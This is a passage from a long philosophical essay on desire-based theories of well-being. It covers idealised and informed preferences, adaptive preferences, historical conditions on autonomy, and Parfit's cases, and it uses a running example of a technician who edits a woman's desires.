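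Rosati (1995) starts from choices in which each option would make you a different person, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream. Your tastes will be the same afterwards whether you eat liquorice or peach. But a person who chooses between living sympathetically and living in "resolute obtuseness" will develop or stifle some of her sensibilities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

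Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove help shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on requiring the adviser never to make a mistake, a standard no moral system could meet. Gwern also summarises two graduate theses. In one, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, much as people do with ice cream. In the other, Anton Tupa argues that the adviser could judge a life from the facts about it, because knowing what something is like isn't itself an evaluation.

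A theory could also require less information. Norlin suggests requiring only what the person is capable of knowing, and Murphy thinks a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. This is probably enough for ordinary advice, since a person can learn that a high-school sweetheart would make a bad husband without living every possible life. A weaker requirement helps less in Bostrom's plastic utopia, where the options would include minds that differ from each other far more than an artist's does from a banker's.

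Rosati also objects that even a perfect adviser could fail, because a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with them to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants for her. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to.

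This would be a serious failure for a theory that starts from desires. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it needn't have anything to do with her motives. In reply to a related argument of Rosati's, Beaulieu (1997) says that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of what motivates her. That gives the blunt woman a reason to listen only if she would like to be kinder.

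### Why correct a desire at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what reason a desire theorist has to correct anyone's desires. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever the watch showed became the correct time, you would have no such reason to charge it. Desire theorists hold that desires make things good for a person rather than detect what was already good, so they seem to have no such reason to correct desires.

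A desire theorist could answer that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he says a great many theories could give the same results, and a good theory needs something more in its favour. The desire theorist could also point out that people try to imagine their options fully before deciding what is good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value to find.

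He makes an exception for philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value. The exception is large because, as Sobel notes, it covers Brandt, Railton and Lewis.

Sobel's own answer is that an uninformed desire is for its object as the person imagines it, not for the actual object. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and no such marriage is available. Information corrects her picture of the marriage by giving her ordinary facts about it, not facts about value. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers can have people cleanse their palates, check that they are equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours, all without any view about which flavour ought to win.

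This is a convincing defence of giving people information, but not of everything else that idealisers add. A furious man and a calm one may have equally accurate pictures of what revenge would be like, so Harsanyi needs another reason to prefer the calm one's wants. Sobel also accepts that the defence weakens to the extent that an idealisation can't guarantee a perfect forecast, which makes his own example of the first kiss relevant again. Dorsey agrees that desire-based theories of the good require idealisation, though not in the way most of their defenders think.

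### The economists' inner agent

Behavioural economists encountered a practical version of the problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on details that shouldn't matter to them. In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug and said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the choosers' median valuation was $3.12 and the sellers' was $7.12.

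One response to inconsistent choices is to treat them as mistakes and work out what the person would otherwise have chosen. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for instance, want policy to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Harsanyi's true preferences are much the same idea.

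Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who do this picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They use psychology to explain the person's errors, which they attribute to the shell, but nobody explains how the inner agent thinks. Its rationality is "simply taken as given", yet it is supposed to have authority over the person's interests.

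The mug shows what goes wrong. The two valuations can't both be right, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The same difficulty comes up with gambles. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Write *u* for how much a person values a prize, and let *u*(0) = 0. In expected utility theory, the first preference means that

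*u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*(500,000)

which simplifies to 0.11 *u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000). The second preference is exactly the reverse of this. So anyone with both preferences breaks the theory's rules, but she could obey them by giving up either one, and the theory doesn't favour either correction.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably made an error. Those options can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no similar ranking for mugs or for the choice between an apple and a Mars bar.

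Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for her and regrets every binge. He says we can work out that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, without supposing that a rational agent inside her already does. Infante and colleagues replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). They acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack, but still think his example makes sense only if we assume an inner agent.

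Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to end the stalemate by defining purified preferences as the ones a person would have if her attitudes fitted together as rationality requires. No process inside her has to produce them, so the definition doesn't need an inner agent. But I doubt that coherence identifies a single set of preferences, because the woman could become coherent either by giving up cake or by giving up her regret and caring a little less about her health.

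Theories that require information but not perfect rationality may be more promising. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends only theories based on informed preferences, first against the objection about inner agents.

### Carlsmith's doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess had long been that idealised preferences are what make anything valuable. In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), he explained why he no longer expected them to provide an authoritative standard. The essay concerns everything a person should value, not only her own welfare.

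He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its design. Engineers could make Clippy as clever and well informed as they liked and check that the instruction in the slot hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and wants that idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. So we can't require the process to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view her values are whatever the process produces.

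A fully informed version of a person might want very strange things. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that no human could understand. He says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but it probably isn't conscious. The ordinary Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Galaxy Joe may be seeing something precious that the ordinary Joe can't see, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

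We wouldn't normally give such a being much authority over the creature it came from. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog should consult a vastly more intelligent version of the dog.

Full information may not determine what a person would want, because her values might depend on what she learned first. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. "Full information" doesn't specify whether her ideal self has read the book, or whether she read it before or after the books that might have protected her from it. Knowing every fact also wouldn't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

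A person could choose the process of idealisation that she now trusts. But she may be torn about which one to trust, and if her present opinion settles the question, it becomes the one opinion she can't be wrong about. Asking instead which process she would trust after idealisation is circular, because we first have to say which idealisation we mean. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect.

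The approval of the person who comes out of a process isn't enough to justify it. Someone could brainwash Joe into wanting only paperclips and into being grateful for the change. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. Suppose ten copies of Joe think for a thousand years, and another ten check each step for a thousand more. It is hard to say why we should stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years.

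All reasonable processes may lead to roughly the same place. Even if they don't, their results may overlap a lot. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so devoting his life to eating bricks would still be a mistake.

A reader of the essay argued that betting on convergence makes sense only for someone whose values are still vague. The argument for the bet is that a person gains by deferring to the processes if they agree, and loses nothing if they don't, because then no answer is better than any other. The reader replied that someone with firm convictions could give up something she thinks worth fighting for and get only the fairly arbitrary result of a process she barely understands.

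**Passivity.** Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and then you get full information. You should now do whatever you would do, but you would try to do what you should. If you treat your ideal self as an authority to obey, you can't escape this loop. At some point you have to choose without trying to copy a better-informed self.

Carlsmith concludes that possible selves are advisers and that a person has to decide which to heed. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self, since how the friend would turn out under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide what to make of it.

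He illustrates this with a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal. He then imagines letting it copy itself, alter its mind and found a civilisation, and his trust fades as the ghosts become harder to understand. At some point, when he asks whether they have gone wrong, he no longer feels that he is looking for an answer that already exists.

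He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary. The theories he criticises may have the same gap, because somebody has to choose a process of idealisation before it can give any answers.

### Two informed Anas

Suppose Ana can consult two advisers, both fully informed versions of herself. They know the same things, but one lived the gamer's life first and the other lived the composer's first, and the first life affected how each adviser experienced the second. Each says how strongly she wants the actual Ana to spend her evenings in each of three ways.

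| | Gamer-first adviser | Composer-first adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the game | 9 | 6 |
| Composing | 6 | 9 |
| Counting blades of grass | 1 | 1 |

Both advisers put counting grass last, so information rules out one of the technician's edits. A score that rose with any strong enough desire couldn't rule it out. But they disagree about the choice Ana actually faces.

We could try taking a weighted average. If the gamer-first adviser gets weight *w* and the composer-first adviser gets 1 − *w*, the scores are

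playing: 9*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 3*w*

composing: 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 3*w*

Playing wins if *w* is more than a half, composing wins if it is less, and equal weights give a tie. The tie is fragile because many other informed Anas are possible, each with a different history. The result depends on how many of each kind we include, which no fact about Ana determines.

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that when a person's informed selves disagree like this, the two lives are incomparable. Being incomparable is different from being equally good. Suppose Ana gets a better piano, and each adviser raises the score for composing by 1. If the two lives had been equally good, composing would now be better. But the gamer-first adviser still recommends the game, by 9 to 7, so the disagreement remains.

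Carlsmith would let Ana decide which adviser to heed. She has a reason to choose the composer-first adviser, because she already wishes that composing moved her more and that adviser is closer to the person she wants to be. But edit F, which makes her want to be moved by the game, would also reverse her choice of adviser.

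## From 1982: where a want came from

The theories so far do not rule out Edit F because each starts from Ana's mind as the technician left it, with or without extra information. Another approach is to look at how a want came about and give less authority to wants with the wrong kind of history.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) uses the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if he gets no grapes, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the standard for social choice if the process that forms those wants may already have settled the choice.

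An *adaptive preference* is one that a person forms by fitting her wants to a restricted set of options. Abundance would give Ana many more options, but she still couldn't spend the same evening twice. Edit D stops her from missing composing by removing her desire to compose, which is roughly what the fox did to himself when he decided he didn't want the grapes he couldn't reach.

Elster didn't object to all adaptation. In his 1983 book, also called *Sour Grapes*, he contrasted the fox with someone who knows what she can't have and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He called this "character planning".

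The fox and the planner may end up wanting exactly the same things, so the difference has to lie in the process. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's work. Sour grapes is a "purely causal process", whereas planning is a conscious strategy. Sour grapes happens "behind the back" of the person. And drives shape the fox's wants, whereas meta-preferences shape the planner's. (A *meta-preference* is a preference about how one's preferences should be formed, changed, weighed or interpreted.)

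None of these quite works. The first fails because planning also has causes. The second fails because most wants arise unconsciously, including the desire to sleep at the end of the day, and nobody thinks that makes them suspect. Against the third, Colburn uses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient desires. If her wish to be obedient leads her to suppress her reluctance without noticing, she counts as planning her character. Yet that wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent-minded women very little.

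Colburn's own proposal is that the fox's preference has a *covert* explanation, one that holds only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Someone who learns about the adverts may disown the craving, or may find that she has her own reasons to want ice cream. Either way, the adverts no longer explain a want that she sincerely holds. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believes it only because they are too high, whereas character planning still works when the person knows about it.

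So a chosen edit seems to be character planning. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Noggle describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wishes he wanted to work. Wishing doesn't motivate him, so he undergoes conditioning, which does. Noggle sees this as a typical exercise of autonomy. Edit E2, which strengthens Ana's desire to compose, is much the same if she asks for it. The technician's equipment changes her desire without giving her reasons, but so does conditioning, and she knows why her desire will be stronger.

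A request for an edit can itself be a case of sour grapes. Suppose Ana has struggled with composing for years and has gradually decided, without noticing why, that it is an overrated hobby. She asks for edit D to remove what is left of her desire to compose. She asks openly and understands the procedure, but she had already adapted to her struggles by coming to believe that composing is overrated, and that belief made her ask. Her consent to the edit doesn't fix this, so we'd also have to examine how she came to make the request.

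### Content with little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea of adaptive preferences to people living in severe deprivation. Sen's examples in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) include a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. Her employers promoted men to better-paid jobs but never women. She accepted this as the way things were, so a survey of her unsatisfied wants would have missed much of what was wrong.

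*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) separates this line of criticism from Elster's. Elster objected that the fox's preference isn't autonomous. Sen and Nussbaum mainly worry that a government which helps whoever has the most unsatisfied wants will pass over people who have stopped hoping for anything. Robeyns notes in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that adaptation is a problem for any view that equates well-being with happiness or satisfied desires. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly or go to school.

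This is a good reason not to measure deprivation by counting complaints. It also gives outsiders a reason to discount what poor people say they want, and those outsiders need a way to tell when to do so.

One option is to discount only preferences that aren't autonomous. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, sees the appeal, because this would let outsiders criticise how a woman came to want something without judging what she wants. But she argues from cases in development work that lack of autonomy is the wrong diagnosis. This approach could count a woman's wish to eat last so that her sons have enough, because she has thought hard about it and has no better option, yet discount a well-paid professional's wish for his career because he never asked himself why he wanted it.

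The diagnosis can also be insulting. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, quotes researchers who say that girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because they can't make decisions about their lives and bodies. Others say that girls in Vietnam can't imagine expressing their own opinions. If a girl leaves school because her family can't pay the fees, there is nothing wrong with her will.

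Khader still wants public institutions to act. According to a review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she proposes that they rely on an idea of human flourishing but work out what to change with the women concerned, appealing to desires for flourishing that the women already have. That seems more respectful than declaring them unable to choose. But it no longer judges a want by its origin, and it brings in the kind of outside standard that Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy was supposed to exclude.

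The dispute is sharper over disability. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others often reply that they have merely adapted. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that this reply assumes that being disabled is worse, when the testimony is evidence against that assumption. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ...” Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. They could have dismissed a contented gay man in the same way.

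Barnes's objection doesn't show that the testimony is always right, and Jayamma's acceptance of her wages was testimony too. But we can see that Jayamma's employers treated her unfairly, whatever she thought about it. Begon's *Disability, rationality, and justice* accounts for this by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well and still be owed a ramp that she has stopped asking for.

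Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, goes further and argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His definition covers wants that people form within limited options from the start, as well as changes of heart like the fox's, so everyone has adapted preferences. Someone who grows up far from the sea may love rivers partly because she had nowhere else to swim, and it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really love them.

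Bruckner distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference. He accepts that not just any reflection will do, and that requiring full information would be too demanding. His account deals sensibly with the river swimmer, but it helps less with Friedman's obedient wife, who would appraise her obedience favourably, or with Ana after edit F, who has no complaints.

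### A condition on how desires develop

John Christman tried to find a historical test that would catch such cases without dictating what people should want. As Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, explains, he began with theories like Frankfurt's and added the process by which a person acquires her beliefs and desires. The condition appears in Christman (1991), *Autonomy and Personal History*, and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes it in full. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

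1. she didn't resist its development when she attended to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance didn't, or wouldn't, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
3. the self-reflection in the first condition is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Being "minimally rational" is a weak requirement. Roughly, a person's beliefs mustn't openly contradict each other, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman said he hoped the model could cover values and character traits as well as desires.

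The condition doesn't require her to have chosen the desire or noticed it forming, and it doesn't ban any particular method of forming desires. Christman says that for any process you might think destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. He wouldn't call her non-autonomous for using unconventional means to get what she wants.

### Beth wakes up with Ann's values

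Alfred Mele's best-known case, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but years of careful thought have led her to value many other things more. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth a set of values like Ann's. Beth wakes up surprised by her new enthusiasm, reflects on it, and wholeheartedly approves.

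In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) calls agents like Ann and Beth psychological twins and argues that their present minds need not differ in any relevant way. The brainwashers can leave Beth's ability to reflect intact and put the new values at the centre of her identity, so that she uses them to judge everything else and rarely judges them. If we think that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's isn't, only their histories can explain why.

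Frankfurt wrote in 2002 that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of his mind, then as far as moral responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, challenges this with the case of an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become nice and who, overnight and without her consent, is given a ruthless killer's values. Frankfurt's view implies that she could be fully responsible for what she does the next morning, which is very hard to accept.

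Mele's 1995 test has several parts, two of them central. A person doesn't authentically have a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and if this leaves her practically unable to shed it. She is practically unable to shed a value when her psychology prevents her from creating the conditions under which she could, and nothing else is going to create them.

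### The technician's three visits

Suppose the technician carries out edit F while Ana is asleep and without her asking. She wakes up wanting the game and wanting to want it. On Christman's condition, the new desire isn't autonomous, because before the edit Ana wanted composing to move her and would have resisted the change if she had been watching. The desire also fails the main parts of Mele's 1995 test, because the edit bypassed her judgement and nothing in her would now lead her to undo it. Both tests improve on the earlier theories.

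Colburn's test is less reliable here. If the technician tells Ana everything, the explanation for her desire is no longer hidden, but she'll probably keep the desire because he also changed the standards by which she would object to it. Colburn claims only that the absence of covert influence is necessary for autonomy, not that it is sufficient, so he could accept another condition.

Mele's more recent condition on moral responsibility doesn't fit her case either. Roughly, it excuses an agent for an action when all of the following hold:

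- for years, her values ruled out even acquiring a desire to do that kind of thing;
- she was morally responsible for having those values;
- recent manipulation, without her consent and through no fault of her own, suddenly and radically changed them so that the action attracts her; and
- she now either can't bring herself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave her and that are radically unlike her old ones.

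Ana wanted to play the game all along, at strength 8, so the first clause of Mele's condition is false of her. The condition would fit much better if the edit had turned her into a torturer. Mele offers it as only one way for an agent to lack responsibility, and the change to Ana may be too mild to meet it.

Edit E2, which Ana didn't ask for, is harder to classify. The technician breaks in and gives her the stronger desire to compose that she had always wished for. If she would have objected to anybody tampering with her brain, Christman's first clause isn't met. If she would have been delighted to watch the desire grow, the clause is met, and the desire counts as hers even though nobody asked her. That seems right. The technician wronged her by breaking in, but it doesn't follow that she should now distrust her love of composing.

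Suppose she asks for E2. She easily meets Christman's condition, provided the request isn't the sour grapes described earlier, and Mele's condition on responsibility applies only to manipulation without consent. But she is consenting to the start of the desire, and she may have to live with it for years. Mele's example is Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. She developed the craving autonomously, but when she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and rationally judges it best to get rid of the craving, she can't.

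In reply to Christman, Mele therefore proposed a further requirement. A person autonomously possesses a desire over some period only if she can shed it, or can't but doesn't rationally judge it best to do so. This gives Ana a reason to ask for a reversible edit. An unscrupulous technician could satisfy the second alternative by making sure she never judges it best to shed the desire, so the requirement is useful only alongside a test of how she came to judge as she does.

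Before the third visit, the technician spends months persuading Ana. He tells her that most amateur composers give up and that players of her game make close friends. When she is tired, he praises her playing, and eventually she asks for edit F. Christman's second clause should decide this case, but it doesn't specify which influences inhibit self-reflection. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who proposed a similar requirement, described the task as separating influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them. He listed hypnotic suggestion and subliminal influence among those that subvert them, but admitted that he had no general account of the difference.

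Colburn's idea is more useful here because it suggests asking whether the persuasion would have worked if Ana had known how it worked. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which advertisers link a brand of cosmetics called Pongo Peach to an unconscious desire for adventure. If the advert openly said "Do you have a sense of adventure? Then use this brand of cosmetics", it would be laughable. The figures about amateur composers, if true, can persuade Ana openly, but the well-timed praise probably can't.

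Some bad influences would still get through. A person can know she is hearing the same message for the hundredth time and be worn down by it anyway. Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists might still work with a warning on the cover. Most edits may come about through persuasion, especially if the persuader is an AI system that talks to Ana every day. So for persuasion, the historical tests depend on a judgement about good and bad influence that they don't supply.

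### Nobody chooses an upbringing

Ana's wish that composing moved her more also has a history. Perhaps her parents had a piano and looked pleased whenever she played it. She didn't choose her parents, and she couldn't have assessed their values when she was three. If an unchosen origin means a want has no authority, none of her wants has any, including the ones she would use to refuse edit F. If it doesn't, anyone who objects to what the technician does has to explain how it differs from what parents do.

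Christman accepts that "no person is self-made", so he asks only whether she would have resisted. But her upbringing also shaped the person who would resist. Friedman's obedient wife might review her whole childhood and object to nothing. Christman recognises this danger, noting that manipulators can give someone a coherent life as well as a coherent set of desires. His defence has to be the second clause, because an upbringing that punishes questions inhibits self-reflection and one that encourages them doesn't, even though the child chose neither.

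This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but a blurry one, since every upbringing discourages some questions. Christman later revised the test so that a person's desire isn't autonomous if she would feel alienated from it when she reflected on how it came about. Weimer objects that her reaction would come from her present mind, so psychological twins would react alike. The revision seems to bring back the problem that led people to look at history.

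Mele answers with a negative requirement. A person doesn't have to have created her own values, but certain things must not have happened to her. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he sees no reason her values couldn't be her own, even though she has no past. Then not having chosen her first values as a child doesn't prevent an ordinary person from having values of her own either.

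Michael McKenna objects that for young children it is "just dumb luck what values they start with", so how they got those values can't affect whether they are a tiny bit responsible when they first act on them. Mele replies with the example of a nice little boy called Mickey, who is about to become responsible for his actions for the first time. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mickey hadn't chosen his old values in any serious sense, but he had learned from the consequences of his actions and changed some of his behaviour. That gave him a little control over what he was becoming, which the manipulators made irrelevant.

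This is probably the best answer available. Parents mostly influence a child through her growing ability to notice, object and adjust, whereas an implant bypasses it. The answer shows what is wrong with replacing values that somebody already has, but it is much less help in deciding which values to give a person at the beginning, when there is nothing to bypass. This matters if parents can one day choose a child's values before birth.

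It is also unclear how the answer applies to a patient technician. Suppose he strengthens Ana's desire for the game slightly every week for ten years, and she has time to get used to each change. Mele's condition on responsibility doesn't cover this, because it requires a recent and sudden transformation. The result under Christman's condition depends on whether we imagine her considering one week's change or all ten years at once, since she might not have resisted any single week's change but might have strongly resisted the whole.

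## From 1984: weighing earlier and later selves

After the patient technician's ten years of small changes, Ana will be glad of them, though her earlier self might have been appalled. Even if the later Ana's wants are really her own, the two selves would still want different things for the same life, and somebody would have to decide how much each counts. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains two cases that philosophers still use to argue about this.

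### The young Russian

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he no longer exists and that her husband is only his corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document, and she refuses.

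Parfit approves of her refusal. He thinks a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. Once they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self almost as if they were two people. The wife made her promise to the young man, so only he could release her from it, and he is no longer there.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) objects that Parfit applies this idea in only one direction. If a later self can't release someone from a promise made to an earlier one, then an earlier self shouldn't be able to bind a later one either, but the young man is giving away land that his older self will inherit. The wife has presumably changed a good deal too, so she may not be the one who promised. Beck adds that if her husband's change of heart amounts to his death, she is now his widow and no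 longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

The joke about the widow has a serious point. If losing his ideals makes the Russian a new person, the young man had no more right to the older man's land than a stranger would. If he is still the same person, he made the arrangement himself and can presumably cancel it. The wife may still be right to refuse, but perhaps only because the peasants should have the land. We would probably feel differently if a young miser had made her promise to block any generosity he developed later.

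Ana could copy the Russian by asking a friend to have her changed back if anyone carries out edit F, whatever she says afterwards. People who write instructions for their care in case they develop dementia put their families in a position similar to the friend's.

### Desires made to be satisfied

The Russian's early and late desires both arose in the ordinary way. In Parfit's other case, someone creates a desire on purpose in order to satisfy it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book (Parfit, 1984), describes a drug that gives you a strong craving every morning, which you can always satisfy because you have a dose to hand. You would mildly prefer not to be addicted, because you dislike the idea and carrying supplies around is a nuisance.

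Suppose the morning craving has strength 9 and the wish not to be addicted has strength 2. If we add up satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, each day on the drug adds 9 − 2 = 7 to your score. By this measure, whoever injected you has made you better off, and a more addictive drug would have made you better off still.

Parfit rejects the obvious repair, which is to ignore desires that a person would rather not have. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state. She would rather not have this desire, since on Parfit's view the state wouldn't be painful if she didn't mind it. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that her agony isn't bad for her.

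Parfit favors counting only *global* preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. For example, if you prefer not to be an addict, you already took the morning cravings into account when you formed that preference, so they don't count again.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the case is possible. In it, you want the injection badly, know that you are getting it and keep wanting it while it happens, all without pleasure. But Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it. If the injections are pleasant, the drug is much like something harmless, such as morning coffee, that a friend introduces you to and you come to crave every day. Few people would say the friend has harmed you. Heathwood also finds it hard to say which preferences are global, because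 you could also consider a single injection as a whole.

That may settle the drug case, but it doesn't explain why the coffee is good for you. The friend might have benefited you by creating a desire and satisfying it, or only by giving you pleasure, or by satisfying a desire you already had for nice things.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige rules out the first of these. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he wrote in "A Pareto Principle for Possible People" (1998). On his view, which he called *antifrustrationism*, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, other things being equal. Only frustration makes a difference, and it makes things worse. The morning craving therefore counts for nothing and the frustrated wish counts as −2, so the drug is bad for you.

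It might seem that this would also protect Ana from the technician, but it doesn't.

| | Satisfaction minus frustration | Frustration only |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's drug, per day | 9 − 2 = 7 | −2 |
| Ana plays the game | 8 − 5 = 3 | −5 |
| Ana composes | 5 − 8 = −3 | −8 |
| After edit D or E | 10 | 0 |

The technician no longer gets credit for strengthening the desire he leaves in place, but he still gets credit for removing the other one, because a desire Ana doesn't have can't be frustrated. He could do just as well by removing all her desires, which would put her in the position of the space heater. Fehige's view also seems to imply that a wonderful life with a single frustrated wish is worse than no life at all, and many people will find that harder to believe than anything about the drug.

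Adding up satisfactions also has strange results. Parfit imagines choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. The endless life eventually contains more total satisfaction. Parfit thinks it would be worse for him, but Heathwood accepts the result. A life twice as long as another and 95% as good in each year seems clearly better, and we can repeat that comparison as often as we like. After fifty steps, each year is about 8% as good as a year in the original life, yet every step looked like an improvement. A technician who adds up satisfactions could use the same reasoning to keep Ana alive for millions of years with very little satisfaction in each.

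### The pill

Heathwood describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new life. You would move to a city you don't like, make friends with people you don't want to know and start a career that doesn't interest you. You could never go back to your family or your old projects. But you would take a pill that gradually made you want all of this and stop missing what you had left. Your present life is good, with some disappointments, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you had while living it.

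Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you. He also says that he would refuse it, and that refusing doesn't seem irrational.

A recent argument goes further and denies that this kind of pill would be better for you at all. If you refuse it, the wants it would have given you never exist, so nobody is left with a complaint. This differs from saving nothing for your old age, which is unfair to yourself because you will have those later wants whether or not you save. But if someone forces the pill on you, he overrides attachments you actually have. On this view, we should satisfy the preferences people have, but we have no reason to create new preferences and satisfy them, and the new ones can't outweigh the old ones they replace.

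With this addition to Fehige's view, a removed desire still counts. If we still count Ana's desire to compose after edit D removes it, she scores −5 for frustration, the same as if she had played the game unedited. Edit E scores −8, the same as composing unedited. So the technician can't improve Ana's score by deleting desires that won't be satisfied.

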